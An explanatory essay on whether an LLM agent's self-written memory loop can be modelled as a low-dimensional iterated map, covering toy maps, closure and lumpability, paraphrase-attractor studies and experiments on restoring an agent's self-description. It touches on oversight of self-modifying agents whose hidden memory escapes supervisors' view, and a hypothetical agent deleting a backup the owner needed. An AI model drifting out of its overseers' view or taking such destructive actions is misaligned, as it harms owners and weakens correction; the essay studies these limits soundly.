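# Limits of modelling an agent's self-written memory as a low-dimensional iterated map

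## How an agent's memory loop becomes an iterated map

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (an AI system that generates text) chooses actions such as running code, searching the web or sending a message. The model itself carries nothing over from one session to the next, so many agents write notes, reflections or instructions for later use. The software around the model adds this stored text to the model's input when the next task begins. This creates a memory loop, in which text the agent wrote earlier affects what it does and writes later.

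The outcome of such a loop is not obvious. An agent might write sterner warnings after every mistake until it hardly acts at all, settle at a moderate level of caution, or swing between the two. One way to study this is with an iterated map, the simplest object in the mathematics of dynamical systems. An iterated map is a rule, applied repeatedly, that gives the next value of a quantity from its present value. For example, a savings account at 3 per cent annual interest is an iterated map, since multiplying each year's balance by 1.03 gives the next. For an agent, the quantity would be a score, meaning a number or short list of numbers that someone computes from the agent's text or behaviour, such as a rating for caution between 0 and 1. A map on one, two or three such numbers is low-dimensional.

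Reducing an agent's growing memory file to a few numbers makes it much easier to plot and extrapolate, but discards nearly all of the text. How much this loss matters is still unsettled, partly because most of the direct evidence comes from loops without long-term memory, in which a model repeatedly rewrites one passage or holds a long conversation.

### One agent, two cycles

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) built an early memory loop from three components. The first generates the actions, and the second scores the attempt. The third, also a language model, receives the score, the record of the attempt and the existing memory, and writes a short diagnosis in plain language. Only the stored text changes between attempts; the model is not retrained. The stored text helped the agent improve. With the loop, the agent completed 130 of 134 household chores in a text-based simulator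 over 12 trials, while a version that skipped the reflection stopped improving between trials 6 and 7.

For example, an agent of the same general design might look after a shop's website. Its first task is to free some disk space. It deletes an old folder, the checkout page breaks, and an automatic test reports the failure. The agent then writes a reflection, which the software saves: "Before deleting a folder, search the code for its name."

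The second task is to remove an outdated library. The software pastes the saved sentence into the model's input, and the agent searches first, finds that the payment code still uses the library, and leaves it in place. The test passes. The agent then writes: "Searching first avoided a breakage. Ask the owner before removing anything shared." Before the third task, the agent reads both notes. The second note depends on the first, which led the agent to search before acting. Without the first note, the agent might have broken the site again and drawn a different lesson.

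An agent can also write new notes more directly from old ones. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulation of characters with written memories. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150, the software prompts the model for a reflection. The model generates questions about those events, and the software retrieves memories relevant to each question, including earlier reflections. The model then writes new reflections from those memories.

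This memory loop is now an ordinary product feature. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the manual page for its programming agent Claude Code, each session begins with an empty context, and the software then loads notes that the model wrote in earlier sessions, up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. Anthropic describes these notes as context rather than enforced configuration, so a note makes some actions more likely but does not dictate any of them.

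### Four things to keep apart

Four separate things could cause a loop to drift, so the model is not necessarily responsible. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) gives each of the four its own symbol in a pair of equations, one for how the agent acts and one for how its memory changes.

The language model turns input text into output text. Its weights stay fixed during the loop, but it samples its words at random, so the same input can give different outputs. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) ran pairs of 30-step loops from identical prompts with no interference. In his main setting, the two loops in a pair finished in different groups of texts about 35% of the time.

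The text state is everything stored or visible that can affect the agent's next step, including notes, instructions, history and retrieved entries. Before the website agent's third task, the text state includes the two reflections and the standing instructions.

The update rule is the part of the software that determines how new text is added to, replaces or compresses the old. If X is the text state and Y is the model's new output, Kaplanski's two simplest rules are "append", where the next X is the old X followed by Y, and "replace", where the next X is just Y. Shinn and colleagues append, but usually keep only the latest one to three reflections. In *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), which uses Reflexion as a baseline, the buffer grows until it reaches the limit on the model's input. The robot-control agent in *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) replaces its old task notes with a new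 version. After each episode it has one turn in which it can rewrite them at most twice, within 32,768 bytes. A bad lesson drops out of a three-reflection buffer after three more attempts, but stays in a rewritten file for as long as the model keeps copying it.

The rest is outside input, such as tasks, users' messages, test results, and web pages. The agent's actions influence some of this input but not all of it.

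### From a page of text to one number

With these parts in hand, one line can describe the whole loop:

X(t+1) = F(X(t), input, sampling noise)

Here t counts the cycles, and F is the language model combined with the update rule. So far the description loses no information, as long as X contains everything that matters. But it is nearly useless for forecasting, because X is a document and F is a program with billions of parameters.

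The reduction takes two further steps. The first is to choose a measurement of the text state, v = h(X), where h might count warning words, return a second model's caution rating, or take a few coordinates of an embedding. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so that a program can compute how similar two texts are. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, embeds each successive text in a rewriting loop and follows the path of the embeddings.

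The second step is the bold one. It supposes that the score has a law of motion of its own:

v(t+1) = f(v(t))

F takes the whole document as input, whereas f takes a single number. Suppose two versions of the website agent both score 0.6 for caution, one because its notes tell it to ask the owner before deleting, the other because its notes tell it never to touch payment code. They may well write different notes after the next task. If f exists, they must still have the same next score, or at least the same probabilities for it. A score has this property, called closure, when its present value is enough to determine its next value or the probabilities of that value. The formula for f also leaves out outside input and sampling noise. In practice, f gives the average next score under some typical run of tasks, and the observed scores scatter around it.

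### Two invented maps

Let v be the caution score, and suppose that each cycle keeps four fifths of it and adds a constant:

f(v) = 0.8v + 0.1

An agent that starts at 0.9 goes to 0.82, then 0.756, then about 0.705. These values approach 0.5, the map's only fixed point, which is a value the map returns unchanged (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5). Each step multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 0.8, the slope of the line, so after ten steps a gap of 0.4 has shrunk to about 0.04.

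The same test works for curved maps because a smooth curve is nearly straight up close. If the slope at a fixed point has an absolute value less than 1, small disturbances die out and the fixed point is stable. If the absolute value is greater than 1, they grow. A stable fixed point is the simplest kind of attractor, which is a value, cycle or region that nearby trajectories approach and return to after small disturbances. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026), which applies the idea to the layers inside a model, gives a general definition that also covers more irregular shapes.

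The second map has a bend in it:

f(v) = v − 2(v − 0.2)(v − 0.5)(v − 0.8)

The subtracted product is zero at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so all three are fixed points. The map's slopes at these points are 0.64, 1.18 and 0.64, so the outer two are attractors and the middle one repels. Every start between 0 and 0.5 ends at 0.2, and every start between 0.5 and 1 ends at 0.8. Each of these ranges is a basin, the set of starting points that lead to the same attractor, and 0.5 is the boundary between them.

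| Step | First map, from 0.9 | Second map, from 0.55 | Second map, from 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.559 | 0.441 |
| 2 | 0.756 | 0.569 | 0.431 |
| 3 | 0.705 | 0.581 | 0.419 |
| 10 | 0.543 | 0.707 | 0.293 |
| 20 | 0.505 | 0.797 | 0.203 |

The two maps lead to opposite conclusions about how much a single influential note matters. Suppose one reflection raises the score from 0.45 to 0.55. Under the first map, only about 0.01 of that gain remains after ten cycles, so the note matters little. Under the second map, the same increase carries the agent across the boundary, and after ten cycles the gap between the agent's scores with and without the increase has grown from 0.1 to about 0.41. Noise only makes the score fluctuate around 0.5 in the first map, but in the second, an unlucky draw near the boundary can determine which way the agent goes.

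Slopes can also be negative, which makes the score move back and forth. This could happen if an agent overcorrects, writing stern notes after a bold session and permissive ones after a timid session. With f(v) = 0.9 − 0.8v, a start at 0.9 goes to 0.18, then 0.756, then 0.295, overshooting 0.5 by less each time. With f(v) = 1 − v, it alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. This two-step cycle isn't attracting, because a small push starts a different cycle nearby. An attracting cycle needs a curved map. If the factor 2 in the second map becomes 12, the slope at 0.8 becomes −1.16, the fixed point there turns unstable, and scores that start near it end up alternating between roughly 0.75 and 0.83. Something similar happens with real text. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) reviews work in which repeated paraphrasing often ended in a two-step cycle instead of one final wording.

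### A map fitted to real conversations

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) applied this reduction to data from conversations rather than memory files. In one task, a model had to rewrite a passage for eight turns under fixed constraints (three bullet points, academic tone, a length limit) while further instructions pushed it to be chattier. They scored the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its word-by-word probabilities and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so a low score means that the tested model was still writing much as the reference would.

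They then fitted the change in score from one turn to the next as a linear function of the current score: change = a + b × current score + noise. This is an iterated map with slope 1 + b and a fixed point at −a/b. They also derived a bound in which the distance from the fixed point shrinks by a constant factor each turn, down to a floor set by the noise. They offered this bound as an illustration, not as a law for all models. With a factor of 0.8 and no noise, it is the first toy map.

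For LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, b was −1.432, which gives a fixed point near 20.4 and a slope of −0.43, so the score overshoots a little and then settles. When the experimenters inserted reminders of the original goal, b was −2.444 and the fixed point was 17.6. Dongre and colleagues take any negative b as the sign of a restoring force, but under the slope rule the score settles only if b is between −2 and 0. With reminders the slope is −1.44, which turns a deviation of 1 into −1.44 and then into 2.09. Taken literally, the fitted line describes an equilibrium that the score moves away from, even though the measured divergence stayed bounded. The most likely explanation is that one straight line fits these data badly, since the reminders arrived only at certain turns and the runs were short. The larger LLaMA-3.1-70B has a slope of −0.05 without reminders, so its next score hardly depends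 on the present one. Independent draws around a fixed average would produce a similar slope.

### What the reduction assumes

Getting from F to f takes four assumptions, and the toy maps satisfy them only because someone wrote them down that way.

Du describes good agent memory as a "sufficient statistic" of the agent's history, a summary that keeps whatever is useful for choosing the next action. The reduction to an iterated map requires much more. It requires closure, a testable condition that a single score computed from this summary must be enough to predict the next score.

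The map f also has to stay the same from cycle to cycle. A new kind of task, a different model behind the same interface, or a notes file that exceeds its 200-line limit can each change f while the agent runs.

The measure also has to be valid. A caution score computed from an agent's notes may track little more than how the agent phrases things. In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) let simulated agents edit a written profile of their own values and moral limits. They warn that self-description, behaviour and a model's underlying preferences need not match.

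Finally, telling one map from another takes enough data. Tacheny makes no claim about what his loops would do beyond the 50 steps he observed, and notes that the classical stability theorems rest on smoothness conditions that nobody can check for a language model. Limited data can mislead even when the map is perfectly smooth. In the second toy map, the first step from 0.55 moves the score by less than 0.01, a smaller change than most caution ratings could resolve. An observer who stopped after three cycles could easily report that the agent had settled at about 0.57, when it was still moving toward 0.8. If every run started above 0.5, the record would contain no evidence of a second attractor.

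## Three views of what the map is worth

It is easy to plot an agent's caution score against its previous value and draw a curve through the points, but researchers disagree about what such a curve is good for. On the predictive view, the curve is a rough but real law of motion, and a few numbers are enough to forecast where a loop will end up. On the descriptive view, words such as "attractor" and "basin" are labels for patterns measured in a particular set of runs, and using them does not imply that a law exists. On the full-state view, no curve through a few visible scores is adequate, because the agent's notes, memory and sometimes weights change at different speeds, and some are much easier to observe than others.

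### The predictive view

The case for prediction starts with the fact that a model rewriting a passage works only from that passage, so it can't recover details that an earlier rewrite dropped. It also tends to replace unusual phrases with ones it assigns higher probability, and those tend to survive the next rewrite. If this happens at every step, many different starting texts should end up alike, and a short description should be enough to forecast the result.

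Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, wrote repeated paraphrasing as a map on texts, T(n+1) = P(T(n)), where P is a model instructed to paraphrase. They ran this map for 15 rounds on 1,000 English sentences with each of eight models. In each round the model produced ten candidates, and the most probable one became the input to the next. They compared versions by edit distance, the number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, scaled so that 0 means identical.

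With every model, the texts tended towards a two-step cycle, in which each version resembled the one from two rounds earlier. For example, GPT-4o-mini's rewrites of a sentence about the US Senate alternated between a filibuster that "serves as a safeguard" and one that "acts as a protection". Wang and colleagues measure this with a periodicity score, which is 1 minus the average edit distance between versions two rounds apart. Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, Mistral-7B 0.71, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86, and Wang and colleagues describe the cycle of the larger Qwen2.5-72B as particularly strong. By comparison, a single direct paraphrase in a test on paragraphs had an edit distance of 0.68, which would correspond to a score of 0.32. A high score isn't enough to show a cycle, because a text that stopped changing would also score 1. The better evidence is the full grid of distances between rounds,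 in which the even-numbered versions form one group and the odd-numbered versions another.

The cycle persisted when each round used one of four prompts chosen at random, and when the model alternated among GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The second result is more useful for prediction because it suggests that models from different companies tend to produce similar wordings. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after every round lowered periodicity only from 0.77 to 0.73, but swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

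The cycle did change form, settling into three steps, when the model also saw the previous version and had to write a text that differed from both that and the latest one. In that loop, the latest text alone no longer determines what the model reads next, which is always the case for an agent with a memory file.

Wang and colleagues link the two-step pattern to reversibility, since paraphrasing a paraphrase can restore the original. They found similar cycles when models polished, clarified, formalised or translated text back and forth, with scores from 0.65 to 0.87. Drawing a lesson from a failed task isn't reversible in this way, so these results give little reason to expect an agent's notes to alternate.

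### Different starts, similar endings

Paraphrasing loses wording but keeps most of the meaning, so each sentence ends in its own cycle. Better evidence that different starting texts end up alike comes from Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They built chains in which a model receives a text, follows one instruction and passes the result to a fresh copy of itself. The 20 starting texts were scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. In each chain, the instruction was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. With six models and five repetitions, this came to 1,800 chains of 50 steps. Software scored each text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

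One chain began with an angry message from an argument about the Vietnam War. After 50 rephrasings by GPT-3.5, it was still a note ending a friendship, but a more polite one. After 50 rounds of inspiration, it was an essay on authentic relationships. After 50 continuations, it was a tribute to a dead friend.

To turn such data into an iterated map, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line for each combination of model, instruction and score:

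final score = I + s × initial score

One application of this map covers 50 steps. Its fixed point is I/(1 − s), and the strength of attraction is defined as 1 minus the slope s. After one application, a slope of 0 brings every chain to the same value wherever it started, while a slope near 1 leaves the chains about as far apart as they were. For example, if I = 0.3 and s = 0.4, the fixed point is 0.5, and a text that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.66, closing 60% of the gap.

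*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (ICLR 2025) highlights in its abstract that open-ended instructions produce stronger attraction than constrained ones, and that toxicity has stronger attractors than length. Toxicity fell to nearly zero within a few steps, while positivity under the "rephrase" instruction largely kept its initial distribution. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers varied only how much change the prompt allowed, from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom again produced stronger attraction for every score except length.

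All 72 fitted lines had a stable fixed point, but this proves little by itself. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation between initial and final scores, multiplied by the ratio of the final spread to the initial spread. A correlation never exceeds 1, so the slope can reach 1 only if the final scores are at least as spread out as the initial ones. How far the slope falls below 1 is more informative.

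A straight line with a slope below 1 has exactly one fixed point. For both Llama models, the distribution of positivity developed two peaks, as a map with two basins would produce. A line fitted to such data can have its fixed point between the peaks, where few texts end up.

The line describes the change from a human-written text to a model-written one, so applying it a second time also assumes that a model-written text behaves as a human-written text with the same positivity did. Perez and colleagues did test the method as a forecast within the 50 steps. They estimated the fixed points from the first ten steps, compared them with the texts at step 50, and judged by eye that the two agreed.

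With the "take inspiration" instruction, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama-3-8B's after one step but more toxic after nine. Someone who used single answers to choose the less toxic model for a long loop would have picked the wrong one. When the two models alternated in one chain, the fixed point often lay between their separate fixed points, but not always, so an operator who changes the model behind an agent can't count on finding the new endpoint by averaging.

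### When the summary settles and the text does not

*Mutation Without Variation* extends the evidence from prose to programs. The experimenters gave a model a program in a small language for steering a character around a grid, along with an instruction to change it. They fed each result back to the model for 300 steps, accepting every valid variant without testing whether it was useful. They then counted distinct programs and distinct "skeletons", which keep the arrangement of loops and conditions but ignore details such as whether the character turns left or right.

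With 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, 87% of the 150 chains visited fewer than 20 skeletons. As a comparison, the experimenters used a conventional method that replaces a random part of the program with random code. It visited about 143 skeletons per chain, so the small size of the language doesn't explain the convergence. They then repeated four of the instructions 30 times each with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with these average results:

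| Instruction or method | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |
| Random replacement, without a language model | about 270 | about 143 |

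The "small mutation" instruction gives the strongest support for a low-dimensional description. Under it, the chains went through about 52 programs on average while the skeleton hardly changed, so a summary can settle even when the full text keeps changing.

The "exploratory" instruction, however, produced about as much variety as random replacement. The experimenters also could not tell from the wording which instructions would lead to convergence, since some with similar meanings gave very different results. Variety also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with a single skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on produced up to 225 skeletons. These comparisons used one run per model and prompt, so the exact ranking is uncertain. But both models that the experimenters tested with and without reasoning explored more with it, and neither Wang and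 colleagues nor Perez and colleagues tested a reasoning model. A forecaster would need to refit the map for each pairing of model and prompt.

### From text loops to an agent's values

The support for the predictive view comes from short text loops of 15 to 300 steps, which received no outside input except deliberate disturbances. The website agent, by contrast, gets a new task in every session, and a failed test can show that its last lesson was wrong. *Mutation Without Variation* leaves open whether selecting programs by how well they work would push a model out of its attractors.

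The three studies measured the positivity and length of texts and the skeletons of programs, not values. None of them tested whether an agent's caution or honesty settles in the same way, so applying their results to an agent's values is an inference.

The inference is reasonable for some agents. An agent that rewrites its whole notes file after each session does roughly what the "take inspiration" chains did, with some new material mixed in. An instruction such as "update your lessons" is also open-ended, and open-ended instructions produced stronger attraction. The evidence applies less well to an agent that only appends notes, because the old wording stays in the file.

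### The descriptive view

Tacheny and Kaplanski use much of the same vocabulary but explicitly decline to claim a mathematical law. Tacheny writes that he has "redefined operationally" the notions of trajectory, attractor and regime, instead of taking them from classical theory. He defines an attractor as the average embedding of a stretch of consecutive texts that stay close together. His algorithm finds one using three settings: how similar neighbouring texts must be, how tightly the whole stretch must cluster, and how many exceptions in a row to tolerate. Unlike the usual mathematical definition, his doesn't require the loop to return after a disturbance. He also doesn't claim that the embeddings are the loop's true state, and he attributes the patterns to the prompt, the model and its sampling settings together.

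Kaplanski calls his measures "operational diagnostics rather than … proofs of classical attractors" and says he isn't claiming a smooth dynamical system in the strict mathematical sense. His basins are clusters of embedded texts. He adds that two runs can end up in the same cluster without either giving a correct answer.

This restraint has practical advantages. Suppose an operator is choosing between two ways of storing notes and wants to know which lets a misleading entry do more lasting damage. The operator can insert the entry in some runs, leave others alone, and count how many end up in a different state. Kaplanski's experiments work this way and need no equation for how the memory changes along the way. Anyone can check the result by repeating the runs with the same settings.

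The drawback of a description is that it gives less basis for predicting new situations. Suppose the website agent's caution score stays between 0.55 and 0.65 for 30 sessions. An operator who holds only the descriptive view can call 0.6 an attractor, but would have to push the score down to 0.3 and watch to learn whether it returns. The first toy map, with its fixed point moved to 0.6, predicts that the score would be back within about 0.03 of 0.6 after ten sessions.

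In practice, researchers mix the two views. In his abstract, Tacheny calls the dynamics of these loops "predictable and controllable", a stronger claim than his stated assumptions support. Perez and colleagues make forecasts with their fitted line, yet describe its fixed point as a theoretical equilibrium and treat attraction as a matter of degree. Bayesian iterated learning would give the predictive view more support because it explains the endpoint. In this theory, a chain of learners converges on the expectations they held before seeing any data. Perez and colleagues avoid this framework because they don't want to assume that language models have prior expectations in the way that people do.

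### The full-state view

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, starts from the problem of supervising an agent that can change itself. Tallam divides the agent's state into five layers: its original training, the later training that shapes its conduct, its written self-description, its memory, and any changes to its weights while it runs. One equation covers them all:

x(t+1) = M(x(t), u(t), e(t), a(t))

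Here x is the state of all five layers, u is the task, e is feedback from the environment, a is the agent's action, and M stands for everything that can change the agent. Supervisors see only y(t) = O(x(t)), a partial view of x that might be limited to logs, visible files and behaviour. A caution score compresses this view into one number.

The layers differ in how fast they change, how visible they are, how easily someone can reverse a change, and how strongly they affect the rest of the system. Tallam gives each property a value from 0 to 1 and combines them into a "governance load", a rough index of how hard the layer is to supervise:

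load = speed × effect × (1 − reversibility) / (visibility + 0.05)

The self-description has the highest speed, 1.00, but it is fully visible and easy to restore, so its load is only 0.02. Memory has a speed of 0.70 and is harder to inspect and undo, which gives it a load of 0.61. Changes to the weights have a load of 0.90. Tallam says these inputs are illustrative, and nobody measured them on a real agent, so the ranking is an argument about where the danger lies.

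If the argument is right, the self-description is the easiest text to score but may be a poor guide to the rest of the agent. It influences which events the agent stores, and those stored events can keep influencing the agent after someone restores the original description. Tallam reports a preliminary experiment in which behaviour didn't return to normal after such a restoration. A caution score computed from the self-description alone would have shown a full recovery.

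Tallam concludes that supervisors should check an agent's stability within each layer and across layers. The claim that only a full-state model is adequate extends the paper's argument, because the paper isn't about one-number maps.

A simple map can still work when the visible and hidden layers change at different speeds, and the difference can even help. Suppose a visible score v moves halfway towards a hidden memory value m in each cycle, so that v(t+1) = 0.5v(t) + 0.5m. If m stays at 0.6, a score that starts at 0.2 goes to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.55, and a map on v alone forecasts it perfectly. If m rises by 0.001 per cycle, the forecast is off by about 0.01 after ten cycles and 0.1 after a hundred. The map becomes less reliable when the hidden layer changes about as fast as the visible one. Tallam's illustrative speeds for self-description and memory, 1.00 and 0.70, are close enough for this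 to be a concern.

The full state may also be more manageable than its five layers suggest. Many agents that write notes never retrain their weights, so only the self-description and the memory change. Both are text that an experimenter can save after every cycle. For these agents, the full-state view only requires researchers to record the whole text state as well as a rating of it.

The framework's equation can't be used to forecast anything until someone specifies M, which Tallam leaves general. Even Tallam's measure of total drift is a single number, a weighted sum of the changes in all five layers, and the paper doesn't give the weights or a way to measure each change. As it stands, the framework is more useful for finding what a simple map leaves out than for replacing the map.

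### Where the views part

People who hold these views could agree on every score in a set of runs and still give different answers to five questions about the website agent:

| Question | Predictive view | Descriptive view | Full-state view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does today's caution score determine the odds for the next one? | Yes, closely enough to be useful | A description of past runs doesn't need an answer | No, because the notes and memories behind the score matter |
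| Will the same rule hold in later sessions? | Yes, if the model, prompts and update rule stay the same | Only new runs can show this | Not for long, if hidden layers keep changing |
| What does a short run show? | Where the loop is heading | What the loop did during the run | What the visible layers did during the run |
| Do more cautious notes mean more cautious actions? | Yes, if the score is a valid measure of caution | Only if someone measures both and finds that they move together | Not necessarily, because other layers also affect actions |
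| Would a different rating reveal the same attractor? | It should, if both ratings track the same property | Possibly not, since an attractor depends on how someone measures it | It depends on which layers each rating covers |

The predictive view depends most on the first question, whether the score has closure. If it doesn't, fitting the map to more runs won't help. The remedy would be a better score or a longer list of numbers, and each added number brings the predictive view closer to the full-state view.

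## Whether one score is enough to predict the next

With the task fixed and sampling noise switched off, a score has closure if any two text states X and X′ with equal scores now also have equal scores after the next cycle:

if h(X) = h(X′), then h(F(X)) = h(F(X′))

If all text states with the same score v have the same next score, then f(v) is that next score. If even two of them have different next scores, f can't exist, because a function can't have two values for the same input.

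Two memory files could have the same score now and different scores after the next task. Suppose a second model rates two files 0.6 for caution. The first has instructions to ask the owner before issuing a refund, changing a price or editing the payment code, and the second has an instruction to ask before any change that is hard to undo. The next task is to clear out old backups. The agent with the first file deletes them at once, including one the owner needed, and then writes a stern note about deletions, which raises the file's score to 0.7. The agent with the second file asks first, keeps the needed backup and writes a routine note, so the file's score stays at 0.6.

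If the task had been a refund, both agents would have asked and their scores might have stayed equal. One score can therefore be enough to predict the next for one range of tasks but not for a wider range.

### Closure when the loop is random

With sampling noise restored, closure becomes a condition on probabilities. A memory loop is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state, if X contains everything from the past that affects the next state and tasks arrive at random from a fixed mix. Scoring the text state groups, or "lumps", all texts with the same score.

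Kemeny and Snell (1976), in *Finite Markov Chains*, call a chain lumpable if grouping its states gives another Markov chain, with the same transition probabilities whatever mix of the original states it starts from. They prove that this holds exactly when, for any two groups, every state in the first has the same probability of moving into the second.

In one example, the weather in the Land of Oz is rainy, nice or snowy each day. The chance of a nice day is 1/4 after either rain or snow, so merging rain and snow into "bad weather" still gives a Markov chain. Merging nice and snowy days does not, because the chance of rain is 1/2 after a nice day but 1/4 after a snowy one. Whether the merged states form a Markov chain therefore depends on the choice of groups as well as on the process. *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes that merging states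 typically destroys the Markov property, so a score that is enough to predict the next one is the exception.

To see what goes wrong without closure, suppose that text states A and B have the same caution score and that C has a higher one. In each cycle, an agent in A moves to C with probability 0.1, an agent in B moves to C with probability 0.5, and agents that don't move stay where they are. If agents are evenly split between A and B, the measured rate of moving up is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30. If 90% are in A and 10% in B, it is 0.14. Both measurements are correct, but they differ because the probability of leaving that score depends on how the agents are split between A and B.

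The rate also falls over time because agents in B leave sooner, so A makes up a growing share of those that remain. If the agents start evenly split between A and B, the rate is 0.30 in the first cycle, 0.24 in the second, 0.19 in the third and 0.16 in the fourth, and it eventually approaches 0.10. Anyone who saw only the scores might conclude that agents become less likely to leave the longer they stay, although the odds in A and B never changed.

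The score also fails to predict timing. Kemeny and Snell show that if a lumpable chain eventually gets stuck in some state, the average time to reach that state must be the same from every state in a group. If C is a state in which the agent refuses all further work, the agent takes ten cycles on average to reach it from A, but only two from B.

### One number for several kinds of caution

A caution score often combines several domains, such as money and deletions. *Inferring Cooperativity From Pooled Measurements* (2026) treats this kind of grouping in general, where an observer sees only the sum of several coordinates. If the original Markov chain is lumpable with respect to the sum, the sum is also a Markov chain.

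Whether an average score is enough to predict the next one depends on how its parts change. Suppose an agent has one level of caution about money and another about deletions, and its score is the average of the two. If each level follows the first toy map, f(v) = 0.8v + 0.1, the average follows the same map, however the caution is divided between the two. This works because the map is a straight line with the same slope for both levels.

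The second toy map, with attractors at 0.2 and 0.8 and a boundary at 0.5, gives a different result. An agent with a caution score of 0.6 for both money and deletions moves towards 0.8 in both, so its average rises from 0.6 to 0.8. An agent with scores of 0.8 for money and 0.4 for deletions starts with the same average, but its money score stays at 0.8 while its deletions score falls to 0.2, so its average ends at 0.5.

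This average settles at the same value that repels scores within a single domain. A researcher who plotted only the averages would see scores of 0.6 sometimes rise and sometimes fall, and could easily mistake the difference for noise.

### Restoring the description but not the behaviour

Tallam's experiment on restoring an agent's self-description tests the same problem on a real model. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the answers and GPT-4.1 judged them.

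The original self-description told the agent to be "careful, thorough, and uncertainty-aware". The edited version told it to be "concise, decisive, and action-oriented" and to keep caveats to a minimum. Tallam compared four agents:

- The control agent had the original description and no memories.
- The edited agent had the new description and no memories.
- The trained agent had the new description and memories from a series of exchanges in which a user asked for fast, confident answers. One message asked it to remember that speed and momentum mattered more to the team than completeness in a first response.
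- The restored agent had the trained agent's memories, but Tallam had put the original description back.

Each agent faced five tasks with incomplete information. They concerned an urgent security patch that might break a large customer's system, an odd payment just below the limit for manual checks, advice to a customer about a possible data leak, a contract with one vague clause, and a software fix that an engineer had barely tested. The judge rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five measures. In the table, "Trained trait" measures the strength of the concise, decisive style, and the last column shows how well the answers matched the description then in use.

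| Agent | Bias to action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Trained trait | Match with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Trained | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Restored | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Restoring the description lowered the trained trait only from 7.0 to 5.4, compared with 2.0 in the control. The share of the shift that remained was (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68, which Tallam calls a hysteresis ratio. Hysteresis means a system's condition depends on its past as well as its present settings, as when iron stays magnetised after someone removes the magnet.

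The control and restored agents had the same self-description but answered the same tasks differently, so a score computed from the self-description alone isn't enough to predict the next one. Tallam had given the agents different memories, so memory is the natural candidate for the hidden variable.

A score based on behaviour has the same problem. The edited and trained agents both scored 7.0 on the trained trait. The edited agent had no memories, so restoring its description would turn it back into the control agent, which scored 2.0. The same change to the trained agent produced a score of 5.4. Two agents with equal scores would therefore have different next scores after the same intervention, which closure rules out.

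However, the scale stops at 7, so the judge could not have recorded it if the trained agent was bolder than the edited one. A finer scale might have separated the two in advance. Their scores for bias to action, 6.4 and 6.0, slightly suggest that the trained agent was bolder.

### How much the experiment can support

The 68% figure is much less certain than the existence of an effect. The experiment covered only five tasks and one family of models. All the averages are multiples of 0.2, which is consistent with a single answer per task. In that case, changing one rating by one point would move an average by 0.2. The judge also saw each agent's current self-description, which could have influenced its ratings.

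Tallam didn't include a fifth agent that kept the original description throughout and received the same training messages. If that agent had also scored 5.4, the whole difference would have come from the user's requests, and the temporary edit would have had no lasting effect of its own. This matters for the claim about hysteresis but not for closure, since memory would be the missing variable in either case. It also affects whether the result is worrying, because an agent that keeps giving short answers to a team that asked for them may be behaving as it should.

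Tallam then ran a larger follow-up, with 240 answers from GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks. It replaced the judge with edit distance and embedding distance, measured between each answer and the control agent's answer to the same task. The memories were now 50 short technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. For GPT-4o-mini, the restored agents' answers were on average 78% as far from the control's as the trained agents' answers were, by embedding distance. For Claude, the figure was 80%.

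Tallam says these percentages don't establish memory as the cause, even though they look like a replication. The edited agents, which had no memories, were about as far from the control as the restored ones. No agent had its description restored and its memory cleared, so the follow-up can't separate a lasting effect of memory from models' general tendency to answer differently when anything in their input changes.

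The restored agent's answers may have differed from the control's simply because it imitated the short answers that filled its memory. GPT-4o-mini wrote an average of 1,580 characters per answer as the control agent and 575 as the restored agent. Distance also has no direction, so an answer could be far from the control's without being less cautious. Tallam has planned a study of 2,700 answers that includes the missing condition.

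One reliable counterexample is enough to disprove exact closure, and stored requests for speed would probably affect an agent that reads them. It is harder to establish how large the error is in ordinary use and whether a small change to the model can remove it. People who favour the predictive view can reply by adding past scores to the map or by arguing that the omitted details soon stop mattering.

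### Adding past scores

Past scores can reveal a hidden variable because that variable helped to produce them. Take the earlier example with a hidden memory value m:

v(t+1) = 0.5v(t) + 0.5m

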